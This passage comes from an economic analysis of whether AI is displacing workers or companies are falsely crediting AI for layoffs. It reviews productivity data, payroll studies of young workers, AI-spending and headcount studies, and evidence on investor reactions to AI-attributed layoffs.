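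These figures support Oxford Economics's view more than Brynjolfsson's, because annual productivity growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025 rather than taking off. Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is close to the first estimate for the year to the fourth quarter, but that estimate later came down. He had also relied on a forecast that the economy was growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. The government first estimated growth in business output at 2.6%, then cut that to 1.5%. The lower job count helped his case less than it seems to, since 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of 1% of US employment.

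His comparison with the past decade is also generous. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so 2025 was an ordinary year by that standard. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to figures the bureau released on 8 December. Output rose at that rate while hours worked did not change, which is the pattern Oxford Economics said was missing. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and growth over the full year was only 2.4%.

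Even a sustained rise would not show how many people AI had displaced. The Decoder points out that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth in output even if AI has made nobody more productive. Staff who use AI can also produce more without any of their colleagues leaving. Ma reports a narrower argument from Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm. Information and communication technology companies increased their output in the third quarter of 2025 while cutting staff. Brown blames their earlier cuts on pandemic overhiring, but thinks AI is helping now, because the cuts continued even as business boomed. That is a reasonable inference for one industry, though companies that hired far too many people might need several years to reduce their staff.

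The test is also not sensitive enough to detect the layoffs in dispute. If AI had replaced all 142,393 people with no loss of output, it would have raised output per worker by about 0.08%. The government revised its productivity figure for the year ending in the fourth quarter of 2025 by more than three times that amount. Oxford Economics is justified in saying that AI is not replacing people "on a significant scale", but the productivity figures don't support its suspicion that companies are making bad news look better. That suspicion needs other evidence, such as what companies gain by citing AI.

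### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of displacement comes from ADP, which handles payroll for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed group of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The title refers to workers aged 22 to 25. AI might be expected to affect them first because much of their value to an employer is knowledge from textbooks and courses, which language models have also learned, while older colleagues know things that nobody has written down.

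The researchers divide occupations into five groups by Eloundou's score and compare employment with its level in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, their employment would now be 1.10 times its starting level, but it is 0.89 times:

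0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers had no similar shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

A gap this large can coexist with a calm labour market because it affects so few people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The 21-point difference in growth therefore represents, at most, this share of all the jobs in the sample:

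10% × 57% × 21% = 1.2%

Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the absence of widespread displacement as their first finding.

They also used Anthropic's data to check whether the way people use AI matters. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over to Claude, with no such decline where users mainly work alongside it. This is harder to explain by a general slump in office work, because there is no obvious reason such a slump would depend on how people use a chatbot.

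Customer service shows the same split by age. In ADP figures reproduced by SIEPR, employment of the youngest customer service representatives has dropped notably since late 2022, while employment of older ones has held roughly steady or grown. Customer support had not disappeared, contrary to Altman's July 2025 statement that it was "gone", but new entrants were finding it harder to get in.

An AI tool can reduce the number of beginners a company hires even if it helps beginners most. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave support agents at a large call centre an AI assistant. Novice and less skilled agents resolved 30% more problems an hour, while the best agents gained nothing. If the number of problems stays the same, an employer needs only 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77 times as many novices, or 23% fewer.

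### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the decline. The biggest difficulty is that the gap between more and less exposed occupations shrinks when they account for education. Among firms they could follow since 2018, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. Among firms followed since 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

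The better figure depends on why graduate occupations did badly. If the pandemic damaged students' education and employers became warier of graduates, the larger figure includes harm that AI didn't cause. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the smaller figure is too low. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

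The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, when people could do office work from home and many other workplaces were closed. The relative position of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points, then fell by about 30. The fall had erased the initial gain by about November 2022, and the remaining 17 points came later. The reversal of pandemic overhiring is therefore a poor explanation for the later fall, unless employers overcorrected for more than three years.

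ADP's clients aren't typical of American employers either. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and includes only firms that survived the whole period. The researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 points in the survey, small enough to be due to chance.

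The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did worse than the least exposed at ADP's clients but much better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain part of the difference, but the results still suggest that young people who can't get office jobs at large companies may be finding them in hospitals, schools and government. If the national gap is a sixth of ADP's, the 1.2% of jobs calculated above becomes 0.2%.

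Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations was already falling during those months. AI could do very little office work in 2022. SIEPR thinks other causes probably explain the early decline and that AI becomes a plausible cause from about 2024, when the models were better and more companies used them.

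Two findings count against interest rates as the explanation. The Stanford estimate is almost unchanged when adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau paper that uses government employment records, found that highly exposed industries are not particularly sensitive to monetary policy. It also found that hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out. That is surprisingly early for an effect of AI, because few employers can have replaced anyone with the ChatGPT of late 2022. If AI caused the drop, employers were probably holding back in anticipation.

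Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates look for work. Including people who wanted a job but weren't searching made no difference. This finding can be partly reconciled with the Stanford paper, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed but still missing from the exposed occupations.

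### Fewer openings, not more layoffs

Altman's claim is about layoffs, so it matters whether young people are losing jobs or failing to get them. Atkinson and Yamco's Dallas Fed study, *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, tracked how people moved in and out of work. Workers aged 20 to 24 in exposed occupations were not becoming unemployed more often than before, and those who were unemployed found jobs about as fast as other groups did. But among people entering the labour force, for instance straight from college, the proportion who found work in a highly exposed occupation within a month had dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023.

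The payroll records agree. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs whether or not AI could do much of the work, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues do cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.)

The numbers in the Dallas study are small. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of young people working in the most exposed occupations slipped from 16.4% to 15.5%. Young workers are about 9% of the labour force, so the number of missing jobs is roughly:

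0.9% × 9% × 170,000,000 = 138,000

Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if all of those people were out of work, national unemployment would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and they warn that something other than AI may be responsible. The 138,000 figure happens to be almost the same as the number of cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, but nobody announced these missing jobs and no list of layoffs includes them.

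A much larger estimate appeared in November. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. By the report's estimate, the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The report, too, concludes that employers never hired the missing workers.

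The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is based on extending the pre-pandemic growth trend for nearly seven years. If annual growth would have been 0.2 percentage points lower than before the pandemic, the shortfall is about a third smaller. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain some of it. Still, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so white-collar employment is weak even without the projection, though the cause is uncertain.

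If AI mainly reduces hiring, Altman can be right both that companies wrongly blame AI for some layoffs and that AI displaces some workers. AI washing concerns layoffs because companies have to explain those to staff and investors. They don't have to explain vacancies they never advertise, and displacement may be happening there. For example, a company could falsely blame AI for laying off 500 managers it never needed, and in the same year hire 50 fewer graduates because AI now does their work.

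In May, Altman said AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he expected. The Stanford figures don't prove him wrong, but they make entry-level work an odd example of good news, because it is the one area where researchers have found a substantial decline.

### How far the data lag behind the technology

Altman and others say AI improved sharply around the end of 2025. Data that stop before then can only show the effects of weaker models.

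| Source | Latest data |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey, as used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2024 |
| Oxford Economics | 2025 |
| Atkinson and Yamco | September 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, payroll records | June 2026 |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 |
| Official productivity figures | September 2026 |

The first three sources contain no evidence about the better models. The payroll records cover about six months with them, and employers need time to buy a system, learn to use it and decide whom not to hire. None of the employment studies in the table covers the models released in autumn 2026. Exposure scores also become outdated. The ratings in the Stanford paper's main results come from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and the index that SIEPR uses for its unemployment figures dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If AI has since become good at work with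 low exposure scores, any workers it displaces there would worsen the figures for the less exposed occupations and hide part of the effect.

The monthly jobs report is more up to date but much less detailed. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Weak hiring without rising unemployment is what one would expect from the studies of young workers, but one month's total could have many other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish their payroll comparison every month. If AI's effect on jobs does become palpable, as Altman predicts, the gap in that comparison should widen or begin to appear among workers over 30.

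## Company records that link AI use to staffing

Labour statistics don't record which employers use AI, so they can't show whether a company that blamed AI for its layoffs was using any. To find out, researchers have begun combining staffing figures with payments to AI suppliers, job advertisements and annual reports. The companies that use the most AI have mostly grown, though this may be partly because growing companies buy more AI.

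### Do companies that blame AI use it?

Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online professional profiles and job postings, analysed companies that had publicly attributed layoffs to AI. Many had expanded AI-related roles while cutting others, as a company reorganising around the technology would. But nearly half of the companies showed weak or declining AI adoption.

This only partly supports Altman's June claim that the companies blaming AI were generally "the ones adopting AI the least". The "nearly half" figure also doesn't measure how common AI washing is, because, like Forrester's finding about companies without a mature AI system, it doesn't distinguish layoffs that used AI as a pretext from those made in anticipation of what AI will do. A company that uses a lot of AI may still have cut jobs it never needed.

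The result also depends on how adoption is measured. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) counts a company as an adopter when it advertises for "AI integrator" roles. If the analysis of layoffs used a similar measure, it would understate adoption at companies that bought a finished chatbot and hired nobody to install it, and at companies that had frozen all hiring, as many do around a layoff.

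In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to score each company's AI adoption for the year from the passages about AI in its annual report to the SEC. A score of 1 means the report describes no current use of AI, and 3 means AI is part of particular products or processes. A score of 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects financial results from it, and 5 means AI is central to the business. In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5.

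Amazon has scored 5 for AI use every year since 2020. Block rose from 3 to 4 in 2025, and Allstate, the insurer that cited AI for job cuts in November 2026, scored 3 in 2025. By this measure, all three companies were using AI before the layoffs. But heavy use is weak evidence of why a company cut jobs, because Amazon has the highest score of the three and its chief executive denied that AI had driven the October 2025 layoffs.

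The scores also depend on what companies choose to write. Companies finish each year's report early the following year. For Block, that was about when Jack Dorsey announced his AI layoffs, so its higher score may partly reflect his claims. Apple, which sells phones with AI features, has scored 1 every year since 2016.

### The heaviest spenders on AI grew

Ramp processes card payments and bills for other businesses, so it can see when they start paying for AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked those payments to Revelio's staffing records for 21,559 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a company as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes one-off trials by employees.

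They then divided the adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. The top third averaged $33.67 a month per employee, and the rest averaged $2.78.

Kharazian and colleagues compared companies that adopted AI with companies that adopted it later and ended up in the same spending group, allowing for differences between industries. A comparison with companies that never adopted AI would be misleading, because the adopters were already growing faster. If one company starts paying for AI in March 2024 and a similar one starts in March 2025, the second company's development during that year gives some idea of how the first would have developed without AI.

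Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders had on average 10.2% more employees than this comparison predicted, and 12.0% more in entry-level jobs. Their customer service staff, who do the kind of work Salesforce says AI now does for it, also grew by about 6%. This matches another of Altman's June remarks, that the biggest adopters among the companies he knew were hiring the most.

The light spenders had 0.6% fewer employees than predicted, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of nearly 3%, so a modest cut is also possible. For the average light spender, with 193 employees, a 4% cut would be about eight jobs.

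### Growing companies also buy AI

The heavy spenders averaged 27 employees and typically grew 8.9% a year before adopting AI, compared with 1.6% for companies that never adopted it. Venture capital investors had backed 34% of adopters but fewer than 10% of non-adopters. A start-up that raises $10 million will probably hire people and buy AI subscriptions in the same few months, even if the AI turns out to be useless. Comparing it with a similar start-up that is still looking for investors doesn't show what the funded one would have done without AI.

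The paper contains a warning sign of this problem. If the comparison were sound, the heavy spenders and the later adopters should have grown alike before the heavy spenders bought AI. The researchers checked 11 of the months before adoption and found a statistically significant difference in three of them. Chance alone would produce about half a month:

11 × 5% = 0.55

The light spenders passed the same check in every month.

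The size of the effect is also suspicious. The gap between heavy spenders and later adopters kept widening and reached about 32% after 18 months. For a company with 27 employees, that means:

27 × 32% = 8.6 extra people

At the group's average salary of $125,683, they would cost more than $1 million a year. The company's initial AI bill would be:

27 × $33.67 = $909 a month

That is about $11,000 a year, although Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that the spending rises later. It seems more likely that much of this growth would have happened anyway, but AI tools may be worth far more than they cost.

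Paul Roetzer of SmarterX called the research "basically meaningless" because it doesn't show how many people these companies would have hired without AI (Ellison, 2026, *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing*). That is too harsh, since the later adopters provide an estimate of that number, though probably one that makes AI's effect on hiring look better than it is. The study is good evidence that small companies don't usually shrink soon after they start spending heavily on AI.

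The study is much weaker evidence about the big layoff announcements. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told readers of Ramp's newsletter to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI. He may be right, but a company with 27 employees isn't comparable to one that lays off 4,000 people, and the study didn't look at the reasons any company gave for layoffs.

Revelio Labs found an even larger difference using job advertisements. Companies that had advertised for AI integrators grew 27% more than other companies, but they too had been growing faster beforehand. This method favours growing companies because a company that isn't hiring can't advertise for an AI integrator.

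The two sources disagree about junior staff. In Revelio Labs' data, senior jobs at adopters grew by 31% and junior ones by 6%. At Ramp's heavy spenders, the share of employees in entry-level jobs rose by about 1.1 percentage points. But that share fell by 0.5 points at the light spenders, which are much larger companies, so differences in company size between the samples may explain part of the disagreement.

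### Companies that replaced freelancers

A company can replace freelancers with AI without reducing its headcount, because freelancers aren't its employees. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares what companies paid for freelance work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with what they spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, up to the third quarter of 2025. Ryan Stevens also worked on the Ramp and Revelio study.

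More than half of the businesses that used freelance marketplaces in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. To find out whether AI was responsible, Stevens grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to freelancers before ChatGPT came out, since those that depended most on freelancers had the most to gain from replacing them. By late 2025, the share of total spending that went to the marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the most dependent companies than at the least dependent ones, and the share that went to AI had risen by 0.8 points more.

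He estimated from these changes that the most dependent companies replaced each dollar of freelance work with about three cents of AI. The rounded figures imply slightly more:

0.8 ÷ 15 = 0.053, or about five cents

For the next group, the estimate was 30 cents, and he thinks the true figure probably lies between three and 30.

None of these figures is the price of getting the same work done by AI. They leave out spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of anyone who writes the prompts or checks the results. Companies may also have given some of the work to their own employees, or stopped needing it.

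The grouping probably also exaggerates the fall, because a company in the middle of a large freelance project in spring 2022 would be placed in the most dependent group and then spend less once the project ended. Stevens acknowledges that this group had been spending significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But the later drop was much larger and lasted, so AI probably replaced a good deal of freelance work.

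Replacing freelancers with AI need not reduce total employment. A company that replaces $100,000 of freelance work with $3,000 of AI saves $97,000, enough to cover the average salary of $93,847 at the companies in the Ramp and Revelio study that never adopted AI. If the company hires somebody with the savings, its headcount rises, though the freelancers have to look for other clients. Stevens notes that demand for people who set up and maintain AI could grow faster than AI replaces labour.

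This is still displacement for the freelancers, and some of the most direct evidence of it, but layoff counts don't include it or unfilled vacancies.

### Large companies

Companies in the S&P 500 share index are closer in size to the ones that make headlines for layoffs. The median company in Yu and colleagues' sample had 20,000 employees. They checked how headcount at each of 510 companies changed as the company's AI score changed between 2016 and 2025, after allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year.

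Technology companies employed more people at every higher level of AI use than at the lowest, from about 7% more at a score of 2 to 36% more at a score of 5. Elsewhere, companies that scored 2 to 4 employed about 2% to 6% fewer people than at a score of 1. For the median company, the larger figure would mean:

20,000 × 6% = 1,200 fewer people

That is the nearest any of these studies comes to showing that established companies shrink as they use more AI. (Non-technology companies that scored 5 were about 20% larger, but that result depends on only 19 cases.)

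AI did not necessarily cause the loss of 1,200 people, because a company that is already struggling may both cut staff and turn to AI to save money. If AI had taken over the work of those employees, each remaining employee should also bring in more revenue, but Yu and colleagues found no such gain. They don't treat any of their results as causal, and they suspect that large technology companies adopt AI because they have the money and data for it.

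The period the data cover is also a problem. Half of it is before 2021, when AI in an annual report might mean fraud detection or demand forecasting. The data stop in 2025, so they don't cover the year when employers attributed far more job cuts to AI than ever before. Yu and colleagues write that headcounts "do not yet show large-scale contraction" but that layoffs could follow.

### Why the results differ

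| Study | Companies | Measure of AI use | Staffing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | 27 employees on average | Payments to AI suppliers | 10.2% more employees |
| Kharazian and colleagues, light spenders | 193 employees on average | Payments to AI suppliers | No clear change |
| Revelio Labs | US companies that had been hiring | Job advertisements | 27% more growth |
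| Stevens | Buyers of online freelance work | Payments to OpenAI and Anthropic | Less spending on freelancers |
| Yu and colleagues, technology | Large listed companies | Annual reports | More employees |
| Yu and colleagues, other industries | Large listed companies | Annual reports | 2% to 6% fewer at scores of 2 to 4 |

Some of these results differ because they concern different kinds of workers. Freelancers are the easiest to replace, since a client can stop using them at once and owes them no severance pay. Company size also matters. A start-up with 27 employees usually has more work than it can handle and can use AI to take on more of it, while a large manufacturer or insurer may have little room to grow and may instead use AI to save money by employing fewer people.

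Selection explains much of the rest, because every study in the table compares companies that chose to use AI with companies that didn't, or with earlier years, and that choice is usually related to how business is going. SIEPR cites a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records. The study found that AI had changed how people divided their time between tasks but had not yet affected employment, hours or earnings. That result is closer to the executive surveys, in which most companies reported no effect, than to growth of 10% or 27%.

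Growth at the companies that adopt AI is also compatible with fewer jobs overall. Suppose two rival companies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while the other shrinks to 80. A study comparing them would find that the adopter ended up with 38% more employees:

110 ÷ 80 = 1.38

Yet the two companies together have lost ten jobs. If the shrinking company blamed AI for its layoffs, it would be right, even though it didn't use AI itself.

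Lisa Simon, Revelio's chief economist, who co-wrote the Ramp study, also sees no contradiction between staff growth at companies that adopt AI and the weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations. In Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026), she says that overall demand for those occupations is falling even as companies that use AI successfully add staff. Employers who haven't yet adopted AI may be holding back on hiring because they expect to need fewer people. In The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026), she said that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, but that she didn't find the big layoff announcements "really that credible". Altman took a very similar position in February.

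### How to measure the washed share

None of these studies estimates how many of the layoffs blamed on AI would have happened anyway. To estimate that, researchers would list companies that had named AI as a reason for layoffs and match each one with similar companies that had not adopted AI. They would match on industry, size, recent sales, profits, hiring from 2020 to 2022 and earlier rounds of cuts, using figures from before the layoffs were announced, because the layoffs themselves change a company's costs and profits.

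The cuts at the matched companies would then stand in for what the first group would have done without AI. Suppose the companies that blamed AI cut 10% of their staff over two years, and the matched companies cut 7%. The washed share is:

7% ÷ 10% = 70%

Unlike the 700 jobs in the earlier worked example, the 7% is something researchers could observe.

They would also need to track output and rehiring, including rehiring through contractors and suppliers abroad. If the companies that blamed AI kept up their output with fewer people while the matched companies could not, AI was probably doing some of the work. If they soon rehired, they had probably cut jobs in anticipation of gains from AI that didn't come. Those cuts would not be AI washing under the strict definition. They could also be compared with cuts at companies that used just as much AI but never blamed it. If both groups cut the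 same share of their staff, an outsider learns nothing from the explanation except how much AI the company uses.

Suitable companies for comparison would be hard to find. Only about 5% of the 76 technology companies in Yu and colleagues' sample described no use of AI in their 2025 reports:

76 × 5% = 3.8

One of those four or so companies is Apple, a poor example of a business untouched by AI. Companies without AI may also be cutting jobs because rivals with AI are taking their customers, or because they expect to adopt it soon. Researchers would then count layoffs that AI had caused as layoffs that would have happened anyway, and overestimate the washed share.

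The answer would also be imprecise. Suppose the study had 50 companies that blamed AI, each with one match, and that the gap in cuts between a company and its match typically varied by ten percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. The average gap of three points would then have a margin of error of:

1.96 × 10 ÷ √50 = 2.8 points

The true gap could be between 0.2 and 5.8 points, so the share of layoffs blamed on AI that companies would have made anyway could be between 42% and 98%. Researchers would need data from four times as many companies to halve that range. They would also need records of AI use at large employers as detailed as Ramp's records for small ones, and AI suppliers are the most likely to have them.

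## Why a company would credit AI: share prices, incentives and economic models

Nobody has yet measured how many AI-attributed layoffs would have happened anyway, so people who suspect AI washing often argue from motive. In January 2026, Oxford Economics argued that crediting AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or "excessive hiring in the past" (quoted by Lichtenberg). If that is right, share prices should respond better when companies credit AI than when they give other reasons. Block's shares did jump, but the wider evidence is much less favorable, and by August 2026 some executives were insisting that AI had not driven their layoffs.

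### What investors can learn from a stated reason

A company that cuts 1,000 jobs may have found a cheaper way to do the same work, which should raise its profits, or it may have too little work for those people, which is a bad sign. Investors can't easily tell which, so the stated reason matters. Peter Cohan of Babson College told Built In that AI is "the least bad reason companies can use". Investors may sell their shares if a company blames falling sales, and the Trump administration may attack the company if it blames tariffs.

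Economists call an action a signal of some quality if it is cheaper or easier for people who have that quality than for people who don't. Will Ahmed, who runs Whoop, a maker of fitness wearables, says underperforming companies use AI as "a convenient excuse" for layoffs. Fast Company Middle East reports that he also planned to nearly double his own staff of 800. Actually hiring that many people would signal that Whoop is growing, because it would be ruinous for a company without enough work for them, but such a company could announce the same plan much more easily.

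Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't check it. Blaming AI for a layoff comes close, since the law deters vague false claims much less than specific ones. Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want the same thing, but a chief executive usually wants a high share price, while an investor deciding whether to buy wants to know what the company is worth.

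An example with invented numbers shows how such a claim can lose its meaning. Of 100 companies that announce layoffs, 30 are efficient, because AI really does let them manage with fewer people, and their shares are worth $120 each. The other 70 are weak, and theirs are worth $80. An investor who can't tell them apart should pay $92. Suppose 27 of the efficient companies name AI, but only seven of the weak ones do. The probability that a company naming AI is efficient is:

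27 ÷ (27 + 7) = 79%

That makes its shares worth about $112. The weak companies notice, and soon 56 of them name AI as well:

27 ÷ (27 + 56) = 33%

The investor has now learned almost nothing, because 30% of the companies were efficient to begin with.

| Weak companies that name AI | Share price if a company names AI | Share price if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 70 | $112 | $82 |
| 56 of 70 | $93 | $87 |

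Even in the second row, a company gains $6 by crediting AI, because investors are now suspicious of companies that don't. So AI washing could continue long after investors stop taking the explanation seriously. The efficient companies lose the most, since they can no longer get $112 for telling the truth.

Something similar happened to job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an online marketplace for freelancers that introduced a tool for writing tailored cover letters. A tailored letter had been a sign of effort, but it lost much of that value once software could write one for anybody. Yet the paper found no change in total hiring, perhaps because employers could look at other information. Investors can also look at other information, such as a company's accounts.

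### Phantom layoffs

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that share prices used to rise on news of job cuts, so some companies announced "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out. Recalling research he had seen, Cappelli said the market stopped rewarding such news "a few decades ago" because investors realised that companies weren't making the cuts.

If he is right, investors eventually learn to ignore an announcement that anyone can make. They may learn more slowly about AI washing. A phantom layoff becomes obvious when the company reports its headcount a year later, but a company that falsely blames AI does cut the jobs, so its headcount is the same as if it had told the truth.

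Cappelli thinks investors are the intended audience for AI explanations too. He advises people to read past the headline, because companies often say only that they "expect that AI will cover this work". "They're just hoping," he says. He is describing anticipatory layoffs, so a company may be telling investors what they want to hear and still believe it.

### Block's jump and CNBC's 23 companies

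Block's announcement in February 2026 is the best-known case of investors rewarding a layoff attributed to AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Watch These 4 Companies, Their Shares Could Rip Higher* (2026) reports that Block's share price rose 17%. A figure of about 24% also circulated, probably from the first hours of trading after the news.

The rise doesn't show that investors believed Jack Dorsey's explanation. Block published strong quarterly results and a forecast of higher profits on the same day, and those alone could have lifted the shares. The savings on salaries were also valuable whatever the reason for the layoffs. If investors value a lasting saving at ten times its yearly amount, the roughly $850 million a year that Block expects to save is worth $8.5 billion, which would explain the whole 17% for a company with a market value of:

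$8.5 billion ÷ 17% = $50 billion

Block was worth less than that. An investor who thought AI had nothing to do with the layoffs could therefore still have bought the shares if she believed Block could manage without the 4,000 people. Andreessen, who thinks most large companies are badly overstaffed, would presumably have believed that.

Three months later, CNBC looked at 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that on 15 May, shares in 13 of them (about 56%) were trading below their price on the day the cuts were announced. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), a Taiwanese report, concludes in its headline that investors had stopped believing the story long ago.

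The tally is weak evidence for that. Thirteen out of 23 is barely more than half, and a fair coin tossed 23 times comes up heads at least 13 times in about one attempt out of three. The widely repeated average fall of 25% covers only the 13 companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change for the whole group would be zero:

(13 × −25% + 10 × 32.5%) ÷ 23 = 0

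The result does look somewhat worse once one allows for the market as a whole, which had been reaching record highs. But the companies had other troubles. Nike, whose shares had fallen about 35% since it cut nearly 800 distribution workers in January and pointed to "automation", sells imported shoes at a time of high tariffs. Salesforce was down about 32% since September 2025, and many investors fear that AI will make conventional business software obsolete. (Market Briefs also lists Fiverr, down 54%, although Fiverr isn't in the S&P 500.)

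Salesforce's shares fell again in November 2026, by 9.45% in one day. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, mentions reports of new layoffs, an attack on software that some of its customers used, and the same fears about AI. The price drop doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

In late 2025, analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs made a more useful comparison by linking layoff announcements to share prices and company accounts. They found that shares fell by an average of 2% when companies gave reasons that should have reassured investors, such as automation. Companies citing restructuring did even worse, according to Clifford (2025) in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*. Clifford describes this as a recent change, since investors had long welcomed cuts that were part of a strategic reorganisation. That is hard to reconcile with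 Cappelli's account, in which investors lost interest decades ago.

The analysts think investors didn't believe the companies. Debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly. This is decent evidence that many of them needed to save money. But it isn't quite evidence of AI washing, because capital spending includes data centres, and a company that borrows to build them may then be cutting staff to pay for AI.

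A company can still have a motive to blame automation even if its shares then fall 2%, because they might have fallen 5% if it had admitted that its customers were leaving. Cohan implies this with the phrase "the least bad reason".

### What a proper test would need

A one-day jump in the share price reflects how investors changed their estimate of the company's value after reading everything it announced that day. If the price then falls over several months, that reflects how the company and the economy did compared with what investors had expected. If investors had recognized a false explanation immediately, the shares should have reacted immediately, whereas a fall three months later could be due to a war or a bad product.

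The jump is also the better guide to motive, because a chief executive choosing her words in March could see what had happened to Block in February but not what her own company's shares would do by the summer. She would care more about the long run if most of her pay came in shares that she couldn't sell for years.

Researchers usually measure a jump with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that movement from the actual return:

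abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

If a share usually moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and it rises 17% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 15.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of these daily figures over several days. Researchers must estimate the share's usual relationship to the market from an earlier period, so that the event doesn't distort it. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026), which studies online messages about companies accused of fraud, uses 120 trading days, ending ten days before the period being studied.

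The share price reaction to a layoff announcement that credits AI combines the effect of naming AI with the effect of the layoffs. *The Price of Permission* (2026) deals with a similar problem by comparing shares that became eligible for certain index funds with matched shares that did not. A study of AI washing would compare companies that credited AI with companies that cut a similar share of their staff and had similar results, but gave another reason. Researchers would have to exclude announcements made on the same day as quarterly results, including Block's.

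They would also need to account for general enthusiasm about AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most sensitive to AI news earned higher returns, partly around the release of new models and partly in a gradual rise between releases. If companies that blame AI for layoffs tend to be ones whose shares already move with AI news, a gain or loss over several months may have nothing to do with the layoffs. The same problem affects the "AI narrative premium" that gentic.news describes, which is based on a correlation between mentions of AI on earnings calls and unusual returns.

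Precision is another reason to prefer a short period. If abnormal returns on the day typically vary by six percentage points between companies, the average for 23 companies has a margin of error of:

1.96 × 6 ÷ √23 = 2.5 points

Over several months the variation might be 30 points, which makes the margin 12 points. A reward or penalty of a few per cent would be invisible. (Both figures for the variation are invented, but plausible.)

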